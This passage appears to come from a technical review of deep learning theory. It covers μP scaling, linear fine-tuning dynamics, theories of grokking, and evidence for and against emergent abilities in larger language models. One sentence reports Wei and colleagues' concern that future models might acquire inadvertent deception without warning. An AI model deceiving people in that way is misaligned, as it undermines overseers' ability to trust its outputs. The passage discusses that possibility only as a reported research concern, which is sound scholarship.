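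Experiment alone could have found the tenfold shift in the best learning rate, but it might not have shown that looking for a single best rate was a mistake. At width 8,192, a language model in the standard setup did worse than its μP counterpart even at its best learning rate, because no single rate suited all its layers. But the theory hadn't predicted that μP needs the special form of weight decay; several groups found this by experiment.

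Kosson and colleagues name several openly documented language models trained with variants of μP, and report signs of similar techniques in Llama 4 and Grok-2. This adoption shows that μP is useful, but the weight-decay results suggest that it often works for a different reason than the original derivation gives.

Many theorists hope that real networks are rough, finite approximations of infinite ones, much as a weather model's grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has made it precise or proved it. One difficulty, as the batch-size problem shows, is that several quantities could go to infinity, and the result can depend on which grows faster. Limits in which width, data and batch size grow together may therefore be better models than infinite width alone.

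### Where real training is close to linear

Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a new task, is a natural place to look for lazy learning because the model already has useful features and its weights usually move little. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the NTK of a language model changes in size during fine-tuning but hardly in direction, with a cosine above 0.99 between the kernels before and after. The cosine between two kernels can't be negative, so a high value is weaker evidence of similarity than it would be for ordinary vectors, but 0.99 is still high. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable when training starts from pretrained weights, if the network is wide enough.

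Small weight changes don't guarantee linearity. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, note that some fine-tuning runs in earlier experiments weren't close to linear. They added a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values, and proved a limit on how much the model can then differ from its linearised version. In a test on film reviews with RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, a moderately strong penalty cut the distance the weights moved by 87%, but reduced the mismatch between the real and linearised models' predictions by only 20%. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 91.6% to 91.2%. A stronger penalty reduced the mismatch further but lowered accuracy to 89.3%, and very weak penalties made the mismatch slightly worse.

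The kernel can still be useful for forecasting. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed it from just 32 examples per task and took its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after a small correction. When they fine-tuned the same two layers on four tasks, they could use this number to correctly rank the tasks by final loss on new data. It was less reliable for choosing which parts of the model to train on a given task, a decision an engineer would face more often.

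Some researchers make fine-tuning linear on purpose. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) describes the role of linear fine-tuning in task arithmetic, which combines skills by adding the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs. In a linear model, the effects of two such changes add up, so the result is easier to predict.

In reinforcement learning, a model's weights can also change roughly linearly over time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, studied models rewarded for correct answers to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value over time, and over 70% of the weights had an $R^2$ above 0.7. In ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples, the $R^2$ values centred on about 0.4.

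A random walk is the right comparison here, as it was for PCA. A line fitted to a random walk has an average $R^2$ of about 0.44 regardless of the walk's length, so the $R^2$ for ordinary fine-tuning is not evidence of a steady direction. The $R^2$ for reinforcement learning is well above 0.44. Wang and colleagues also extended the fitted lines to predict future weights, returning to real training from time to time to correct the predictions, and matched the results of normal training 6.1 times faster.

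Lazy learning doesn't necessarily follow a straight path in time. With squared error, a lazy network's outputs approach their targets along exponential curves. Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noisy rewards, which let only the most frequent patterns accumulate. They found that even weights that changed by more than 5% followed nearly straight lines, and concluded that small updates aren't the main cause. But their mathematical argument assumes the lazy regime, so it explains the straight paths only for models that stay close to their starting weights.

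### Solvable models that aren't linear

Theorists can now solve several models in which both the output and the training are nonlinear. Simon and colleagues list versions of attention, associative memory, modular arithmetic, and networks whose neurons square their inputs. Each model isolates one mechanism under special assumptions about the data, and no common framework covers them all.

Barbier and colleagues have solved one of the most realistic cases so far. Earlier solvable networks had only a few neurons, frozen features, or neurons that were linear or squared their input. Theirs can have several layers and many kinds of nonlinear neuron, with a width proportional to the number of inputs and about as many training examples as weights. They assume that another network of the same shape, with random weights, produced the training data, and they calculate the best performance any learner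 could achieve.

With too little data, even the best learner can't recover the other network's individual neurons. Past a certain amount of data, the learner's neurons begin to match them, a change called specialisation, and its error falls below what fixed features can achieve. In deep networks this happens layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the input. Specialisation is a phase transition in the strict sense, with the match between the two sets of weights as the order parameter and the number of inputs as the size that goes to infinity. In experiments, however, practical training methods sometimes got stuck at worse solutions even when there was enough data for specialisation. The theory predicts that those solutions exist, but because it describes only trained networks, not their training, it has no counterpart to the learning curve of the two-weight network.

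## Grokking as a phase transition

Specialisation in Barbier and colleagues' model is a phase transition that occurs as the amount of data changes. People also use "phase transition" for changes during training, and their usual example is grokking. A network that groks memorises its training examples early, fails on new examples for a long time, and then learns to answer them. Researchers have borrowed several explanations of grokking from physics, but only some of them describe a phase transition in the strict sense.

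### A network that generalizes late

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables. One table was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs didn't indicate that 5 lies between 4 and 6. Trained on half of the table, the network got nearly every training example right within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect close to step 1,000,000.

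The delay before the network generalized depended on the amount of data. On a table of the results of combining two rearrangements of five objects, the network could generalize from 25–30% of the entries, but in that range, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose together. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed, compared with most other changes to the training method.

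Generalization in the division run came late, but it wasn't sudden. It looks sudden in the famous plot because the time axis is logarithmic, which gives the first thousand steps as much room as the last 999,000. On a linear axis, memorization takes up 0.1% of the run, the flat stretch about 10%, and the improvement the other 90%.

Researchers in developmental interpretability, who study how structure forms inside networks during training, have replied that the network is clearly in different phases before and after the rise. One guess is that it goes through many small transitions in between, each to a simpler solution with the same accuracy. If so, the visible rise can no longer be described as a single jump.

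### The algorithm inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network does its arithmetic. It was a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network places each number on several circles. For a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, which takes a school identity:

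$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

There is a matching identity for the sine. From these the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 is $14 \times 8 = 112$ steps around a circle of 113, so it scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong one scores 1.4.

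Nanda and colleagues tested this by intervening on the network. When they kept only the waves at these five frequencies in its output, the loss fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing other frequencies is a better control than erasing random directions, because the discarded waves are the same kind of object as the five that matter. When they erased the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer equal probability.

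They then ran two of these tests on snapshots from earlier in training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, so it falls as the algorithm develops. The excluded loss is the training loss when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network does by memorizing alone.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
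| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops |

The network had learned the algorithm well before the test loss dropped. The drop came during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorized answers. Cleanup took 4,600 epochs, about a third of the training time up to the end of cleanup, so the logarithmic-axis objection is weaker here than for the division run.

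Test accuracy is therefore a poor order parameter, since it barely moves while the algorithm that later raises it grows smoothly. The restricted loss is a better candidate, but it can't forecast the transition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier snapshots. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no notion of criticality that would predict when the transition will happen.

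In 2023, Varma and colleagues treated grokking as a competition between two circuits, one that memorizes the training examples and one that implements a general algorithm. The memorizing circuit needs larger weights for every extra example, while the general one needs about the same weights however many examples there are. The account therefore predicts a threshold in the amount of data, above which weight decay favours the general circuit and below which it favours memorizing. It also predicts two effects nobody had seen. A network that has grokked should go back to memorizing if it continues training on too few examples (ungrokking), and a network trained on close to the threshold amount should generalize late and only partly (semi-grokking). Experiments confirmed both, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

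### Neat representations and large weights

An earlier explanation, the effective theory that Ziming Liu and coauthors proposed in 2022, concerns how the network arranges the vectors that represent numbers. Suppose the network adds the vectors for two numbers and looks up the answer from the sum. If the vectors for 1 and 4 have the same sum as those for 2 and 3, a network that has learned 1 + 4 will also get 2 + 3 right without having seen it. Generalization then depends on how many pairs of vectors have matching sums like these.

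*Grokking as a Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists an order parameter called the representation quality index. The index is the share of cases in which two pairs of numbers with the same sum also have the same sum when the network's vectors for those numbers are added. It is near 0 for random vectors and 1 for vectors evenly spaced along a line. Researchers can compute it during training, which they can't do with most proposed order parameters. But the index is tied to one arrangement of the vectors. On the circles that Nanda and colleagues found, the two vector sums lie on the same line through the centre but usually differ in length, so a network with a perfect algorithm could get a low score.

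In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute grokking to the size of a network's weights. Plotted against weight size, training loss is shaped like an L, high for very small weights and close to zero for all larger ones. Test loss is shaped like a U, low only at intermediate sizes. A network that starts with large weights soon fits its training data, but its weights are still too large for it to generalize. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights into the range where test loss is low. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks and removed it from arithmetic tasks.

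Being able to switch the effect on and off is good evidence that weight size matters, but it doesn't show that shrinking weights are the mechanism. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship as still unclear. The million-step run by Power and colleagues is hard to reconcile with any version of the explanation that depends on weight decay, because it used none. The explanation also accounts only for a delay, and nothing in it would become abrupt in a larger network.

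### A late move from lazy to rich learning

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to when the network learns features, rather than to weight size alone. The network first fits its data using its random starting features, as a lazy network does, and finds better features only after the training loss is low. They expect grokking when the starting features suit the task badly, the network starts out lazy, and there is enough data to generalize eventually but not so much that training and test loss fall together.

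The two-weight network from the previous section shows where the two speeds come from. Start it at $a = 10$ and $b = 0$ with a target of 1, and add weight decay of strength 0.001. The error shrinks to 1% of its original size in about 0.05 units of time, which leaves the network near (10, 0.1). Many other pairs also multiply to 1, and weight decay prefers the ones with smaller weights. The two gradient equations then give

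$$a^2 - b^2 \;\propto\; e^{-2 \times 0.001\, t}$$

so this difference takes about 2,300 units of time to fall from 100 to 1. By then the weights are near (1.3, 0.8), and the neural tangent kernel $a^2+b^2$ has dropped from 100 to about 2. The output has been almost exactly right the whole time. This network has only one input, so it has nothing to generalize to, but it spends tens of thousands of times longer reorganizing than it spent fitting.

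*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyses the same two stages, in which the network quickly approaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly among solutions that all fit the training data. If grokking is this kind of drift, rescaling the network should remove it. *Position* (2025) reports that smaller starting weights, larger targets or a smaller output multiplier all remove the delay, and concludes that grokking is a special case of bad initialization.

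This account fails the sharpening test for a phase transition, though. The drift in the two-weight example is a plain exponential decay. Weaker weight decay stretches it out without making it any steeper, and it looks like a plateau followed by a drop only on a logarithmic time axis. Better features also can't fully explain grokking, because Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, where there are no features to learn. They suggest that it can happen in any model whose search for a solution is guided by both error and complexity.

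### Droplets in a network

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, mean the term literally. In one of their two models, a network learns from a teacher whose answer depends on the input's position along a single direction, through a linear part and a cubic part. The order parameter $\Phi$ is the overlap between a neuron's weights and the teacher's direction. For a network that has settled into equilibrium, the probability of an overlap has the form

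$$p(\Phi) \propto e^{-d\,S(\Phi)}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $S$ is a curve that doesn't grow with $d$. At first $S$ has its lowest point at $\Phi = 0$, so neurons ignore the teacher. As the data improve, dips near $\Phi = \pm 1$ become just as deep.

The factor $d$ makes the change sharp, just as locking $N$ spins together sharpened the magnet's response. Suppose one dip is 0.01 lower than another. With 150 inputs, a neuron is about 4.5 times as likely to sit in the lower one. With 1,500 inputs, it is more than 3 million times as likely, so when a small change in depth makes the other dip the lower one, practically every neuron moves to it.

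Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, the smallest with 150 inputs, 700 neurons and 3,000 examples. They varied the training noise because lowering it has much the same effect as adding data. The networks began to learn the teacher's cubic part once the noise variance fell to about 0.18, and this onset became sharper as the numbers of inputs, neurons and examples increased together. A method with fixed features would have needed about half a million examples to learn the cubic part.

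Their second model learns modular addition, and they could calculate where its transition falls. It begins at a noise variance of about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, with a mixed phase in between. Water vapour under compression condenses gradually because each droplet that forms relieves some of the pressure. Similarly, some neurons adopt the new feature, which reduces the remaining error and with it the pressure on the others to do the same. The error shrinks by about 30% across this range, so even a real first-order transition can show up as a gradual improvement in the network's answers.

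This theory has an order parameter, a jump that sharpens with size, and a predicted location for that jump. Its control parameters are noise, width and amount of data, and it describes networks that have already settled, not how they change during training. To make the equations solvable, Rubin and colleagues also replaced sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance. They report that the gap returns with finite datasets. But the solved theory explains only why features appear abruptly as conditions change, not why a single network under constant conditions takes so long to develop them.

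Later accounts have tended to blur this distinction. *Grokking as a Phase Transition in Neural Networks* credits Rubin and colleagues with describing a transition in training time, and with a formula in which the delay grows exponentially with the height of a barrier between memorizing and generalizing. Supercooled water freezes this way, and grokking might work similarly, but an equilibrium theory doesn't imply that grokking does.

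Other theories do address how long grokking takes. In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022) solved two simple models exactly, deriving the probability of grokking and the distribution of grokking times, and compared the results with networks learning the rules of cellular automata. *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) derives how the time from memorizing to generalizing depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the penalty on large weights. It covers only small learning rates and large batches.

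### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from algebraic geometry, uses the geometry of parameter space to describe Bayesian learning. In Bayesian learning, every setting of the weights has a probability that depends on how well it fits the data. A region of parameter space can have a high total probability because its best point fits very well, or because a large volume around that point fits almost as well.

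With $n$ examples, the data can't distinguish weights whose losses differ by less than about $1/n$. The volume within that margin of the best point shrinks as $n^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. The region's probability is then roughly $e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$, where $L$ is its lowest loss. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the free energy:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

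Learning favours the region with the lowest $F$. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalizes complexity.

In an ordinary bowl with $d$ weights, the loss stays within $\epsilon$ of its minimum only if each weight stays within about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the centre. The volume of this region is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$. A completely flat direction adds nothing to $\lambda$, so a bowl with ten weights and four flat directions has a $\lambda$ of 3. Neural networks have many ways to change their weights without changing their output, so their learning coefficients can be far below half the number of weights.

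Now compare two regions. The second has a loss that is lower by 0.001, but its $\lambda$ is higher by 5. It becomes the preferred one when

$$0.001\,n > 5 \log n$$

which happens at about 54,500 examples. At 10,000 examples, the better fit is worth 10 and the extra complexity costs 46. At 100,000, the figures are 100 and 58. The switch is fairly sharp, with the second region's share of the probability rising from 10% to 90% between roughly 52,000 and 57,000 examples. If both differences were ten times as large, the threshold would be the same and the switch ten times as narrow. In this sense the theory does have a transition that sharpens with size, and a predicted location.

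The crossover occurs at a certain number of examples, however, not at a certain training step. Nanda and colleagues' network had the same 3,800 or so examples throughout, so the formula ranks the solutions the same way at epoch 1 as at epoch 40,000. If the memorizing and generalizing solutions fit the training data equally well, and the generalizing one has the lower $\lambda$, the formula ranks it first at every $n$ and there is no crossover. Grokking would then be slow movement toward a solution that ranked first from the start, and the theory doesn't give the speed of that movement.

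Researchers who apply the theory describe this as a fundamental open problem. Some add that large language models often see each example only once, so steps and examples increase together. That narrows the gap for language models but not for grokking experiments, which reuse the same few thousand examples many thousands of times. Even with fresh data, the formula applies only after gradient descent has reached the preferred region.

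### Testing the theory

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict how quickly grokking happens. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law of chemistry, in which a reaction's rate depends exponentially on energy. If grokking is similar, the logarithm of the waiting time before it happens should be linear in the change in free energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53. Of these, 168 grokked, and a line fitted to their results had a consistent downward slope but a low $R^2$.

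This is weaker evidence than Lakkapragada suggests in counting it as consistent with the hypothesis, though mixed overall. With the signs as Lakkapragada defines them, the formula predicts an upward slope. The Arrhenius law also depends on the height of the barrier between two states, whereas Lakkapragada measured the difference between the states themselves. Similarly, how long a boulder stays behind a ridge above a valley doesn't depend on the valley's depth. Lakkapragada names estimating the barrier as the next step.

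A second test used 60 copies of a tiny network designed for studying superposition. The network's internal arrangement changes in several visible steps. This time the line sloped upward, but it sloped downward when Lakkapragada used a simpler method to detect the steps. Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

Estimates of the learning coefficient itself agreed better with theory. For a linear network that compresses 100 inputs into $r$ hidden neurons, theory gives $\lambda = 100r - 0.5r^2$, and the measurements followed a curve with the terms $87.3r - 0.43r^2$. For polynomials of degree $d$, the estimates fell below the expected value of about $d/2$. This may be because high powers of small numbers almost vanish. For an input of 0.5, the 20th power is about a millionth, so 500 examples can hardly reveal its coefficient, and that direction looks flat in the estimate. If so, the low estimates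 reflect what a limited dataset can detect, not a flaw in the theory. This cause is likelier than the one Lakkapragada gives, that different polynomials can coincide when the inputs cover only a short interval, because two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval.

Unlike the measures of Nanda and colleagues, the learning coefficient can be used as an order parameter without knowing the final algorithm. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the coefficient tracks the onset of generalization during training, even when it is computed from the training data alone. The same study derived formulas for the coefficient in networks whose neurons square their input, and experiments agreed with them. Networks of every width generalized, but the coefficient's final value rose in proportion to width, so a wide network is not equivalent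 to a narrow one with unused neurons.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses a different measure, based on how much the outcome of two training steps depends on their order. This measure rose before grokking on modular arithmetic and on two language-like tasks. At the slowest learning rates, it rose when over 95% of the wait for grokking still remained, which is early enough to be a useful warning but doesn't by itself tell us when grokking will happen.

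### S-shaped curves and induction heads

The dispute matters more for language models, where nobody can read off a simple algorithm and the evidence for a phase transition is often just a step in the loss curve. Critics of developmental interpretability object that such a step is weak evidence. In a linear network, the product of two growing weights follows an S-shaped curve without any competition between phases. Anything that needs several parts to work together could behave the same way, since each part is of little use until the others exist.

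Induction heads are the standard example. They are attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between words, and they continue repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text and "Ada" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace". The circuit needs one head that records which word came before each word, and another that uses this record to find the earlier match. The loss curve has a visible bump when the circuit forms, which critics explain by the need for both parts to develop together.

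Developmental interpretability researchers reply that "phase transition" has two meanings. In a Bayesian phase transition, the region of parameter space where the posterior concentrates changes as the number of examples grows, which is a first-order transition in the physics sense. In a dynamical phase transition, training stays near one zero-slope point of the loss landscape for a while, then moves to another. They accept that an S-shaped curve is evidence of at most a dynamical transition. But if the loss falls and $\lambda$ rises between the two points, the free energy formula implies a Bayesian transition at some number of examples. This condition can be tested because $\lambda$ can be estimated.

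When they estimated $\lambda$ for induction heads, the bump split in two. First the heads that record the previous word began to form, while the loss hardly changed and $\lambda$ fell. Then the rest of the circuit formed, the loss fell and $\lambda$ rose. Only the second stage fits their argument, because a region that is simpler and fits at least as well is preferable at every $n$, as in the first stage. The researchers said they didn't yet understand what was getting simpler. Still, the measurement showed a division that wasn't visible in the loss curve and that the critics' explanation alone wouldn't have led anyone to look for. The researchers have also conceded that Bayesian transitions in realistic networks aren't established, though they consider them likely.

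Hong and Hong avoid the objection about logarithmic axes. In their model of Shakespeare's text, the statistics of word use change abruptly on an ordinary axis, around steps 230–250 of a 600-step run, while the loss stays smooth. This happens in all five repetitions. Other measures change more slowly. The number of different correct words, for example, accelerates between steps 250 and 400, a quarter of the run. The model also produced its greatest variety of non-words near step 250, which Hong and Hong, following Rubin and colleagues, interpret as the disorder of crossing a barrier. A simpler explanation is that the model was starting to write longer strings. There are 26 single letters but 676 two-letter combinations, so moving from one to the other will produce more kinds of mistake with or without a barrier. Hong and Hong leave a comparison of models of different sizes to future work.

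### Jumps between saddles and collective transitions

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for structure to appear in a network, and either can occur in a network learning modular addition. If the starting weights are extremely small, neurons grow one at a time. Each becomes a working piece of the algorithm, tied to one of the circle frequencies, and the remaining small neurons readjust before the next one grows. The network moves from saddle to saddle in parameter space, and only a few dimensions matter at each jump. One could describe the whole process by listing the parts in the order they appeared.

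With larger starting weights, these separate jumps give way to statistical effects spread over many neurons. Greenspan and colleagues place Kumar and colleagues' version of grokking in this regime and describe it as a high-dimensional phase transition. Rubin and colleagues' droplets are a clearer example, because their theory derives the jump. Only the fraction of neurons that have adopted the new feature matters, not which ones, just as it doesn't matter which water molecules are in a droplet.

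The two kinds of jump can look identical on a loss curve, but they sharpen for different reasons. A jump between saddles gets steeper when the starting weights are smaller, as in linear networks, while a collective transition gets steeper as the number of inputs and neurons grows. An experimenter could therefore tell them apart by varying the size of the starting weights separately from the number of inputs and neurons. Greenspan and colleagues expect the pure saddle picture to apply mainly to simple tasks and the early part of training, and they cite evidence of roughly such jumps when small transformers begin to learn text. In larger networks, they expect both processes to occur together, which may make them harder to separate.

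## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

Grokking happens while a single network trains, but researchers have also reported sudden jumps in ability between trained language models of different sizes. A model's loss on ordinary text falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow, following fitted curves called scaling laws. On some tasks, though, small models do no better than guessing, while larger models of the same design succeed.

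### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of these cases. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. OpenAI's GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until it had 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA until it had 68 billion. On a test of word meanings in context, GPT-3 was still at chance with 175 billion weights, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion weights, without the major design changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

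In Wei and colleagues' general definition, emergence occurs when a change in quantity produces a change in the kind of behaviour. They adapted this definition from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt and traced it back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". They also called the change a phase transition, which is a stronger claim. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property as one that the parts of a system don't have, and notes that nobody has established that such a property must be abrupt or unpredictable. For example, a lump of gold is shiny and a gold atom isn't, but the shine need not appear all at once at some number of atoms.

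Steinhardt, Dan Hendrycks, and Victoria Krakovna and coauthors were among those who concluded that a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning. Wei and colleagues mentioned inadvertent deception and harmful content as risks that might exist only in future models. If they are right, safety tests on one model are weak evidence about the next, larger one.

### How a scoring rule can make a jump

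*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposes that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

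| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 is the largest per-token improvement in the table, but it adds only 11 points to the score, while going from 0.8 to 0.99 adds 79. On a test with 100 questions, the weakest model would probably score zero and appear to lack the ability.

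To connect this to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of weights $N$. For an answer of $T$ tokens, this gives

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \exp\!\left(-T\,(N/c)^{-a}\right)$$

where $c$ and $a$ are positive constants. Take $a = \tfrac{1}{2}$ for illustration. A model then has to be 100 times larger to do as well on ten-token answers as on one-token answers. But the climb from 10% to 90% accuracy takes a 480-fold increase in size in both cases. So on the usual logarithmic axis, a longer answer delays the rise without making it any steeper. It looks more abrupt because the models that people happen to have tested include the long flat stretch at the start.

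Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy seemed to jump when answers were four or five digits long. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would need correcting, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got more whole answers right than expected by chance.

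"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that people had labelled emergent there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. This would be weaker evidence that the scoring rules cause the jumps if most tasks used those rules. As a more direct test, the paper rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared.

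If scoring rules can create jumps, researchers should be able to produce new ones on purpose. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with image networks, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. One family of networks compressed photos through a narrow layer and then reconstructed them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers instead counted the photos with an error below a suitably chosen fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters also improved steadily on single characters, but seemed to jump when they had to get every character in a sequence right.

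In an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models. The published study makes a more limited claim, that language models may well have emergent abilities and only some of the reported ones seem to be mirages.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Some tasks are all-or-nothing. A computer program with one wrong character may not run, even if the rest is correct. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measures people care about, including in policy, are often all-or-nothing too. A smooth measure might give earlier warning, but only if we know how to convert it into the score that matters. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores stayed flat, but this didn't let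 them predict when the scores would rise.

Other jumps remain even with smooth measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same body of text and plotted their test scores against their loss instead of their size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (mathematics word problems), scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. For MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark, the bend remained when the researchers measured the probability the models gave to the right option.

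The Brier score did improve before that point, but smooth measures can be misleading too. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option gets an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while one that gives each option 25% gets 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score by spreading its confidence evenly, without getting better at picking the right answer. Du and colleagues found that their models did no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement may have the same explanation.

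### The same model, trained again

Most scaling curves show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At every model size, they used 200 random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped. The split remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer.

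A gradual change in the chance of success can easily produce a jump on a graph. Suppose that chance is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. Someone who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single switch from failure to success, and the size at which it occurs depends on luck.

One change in these experiments was itself abrupt. No run succeeded below a minimum size, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. These sizes were well below those at which most runs succeeded, so an ordinary scaling curve would put the threshold too high.

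Retraining large models hundreds of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of pretrained Qwen2.5 language models and continued training with 80 seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, copies of the 0.5-billion-weight model split into two groups, while copies of the 1.5-billion-weight model all scored around chance or better. The split mainly reflected whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

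In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten complete training runs for each of five sizes of the Pythia language model. Every model with 160 million or 410 million weights learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some smaller models never did. Among the runs that learned it, the timing varied widely, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

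They also looked for the cause by intervening on attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each attention head draws on. They copied the patterns of 16 heads from the first saved model that had the ability into the last one that didn't, which recovered most of the missing performance. They had picked those heads for their large effect, which favours a positive result. A task with a known solution gave a cleaner test. Each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits, and models normally learned the task in long plateaus and sudden drops. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged the attention towards the correct bits, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned almost immediately.

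### Forecasting the next ability

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability in a smaller model if that ability is about to appear in larger ones. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on more examples made abilities appear in weaker models. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it to predict when an ability would appear in a model given only a few examples in its prompt. For MMLU and GSM8K, they could forecast the point of emergence using models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it. For two other benchmarks, they needed about half. Larger models had already passed all four tests, so the forecasts were checked against known results. OpenAI had made forecasts across a 1,000-fold gap in computation, but only for abilities that had already begun to improve.

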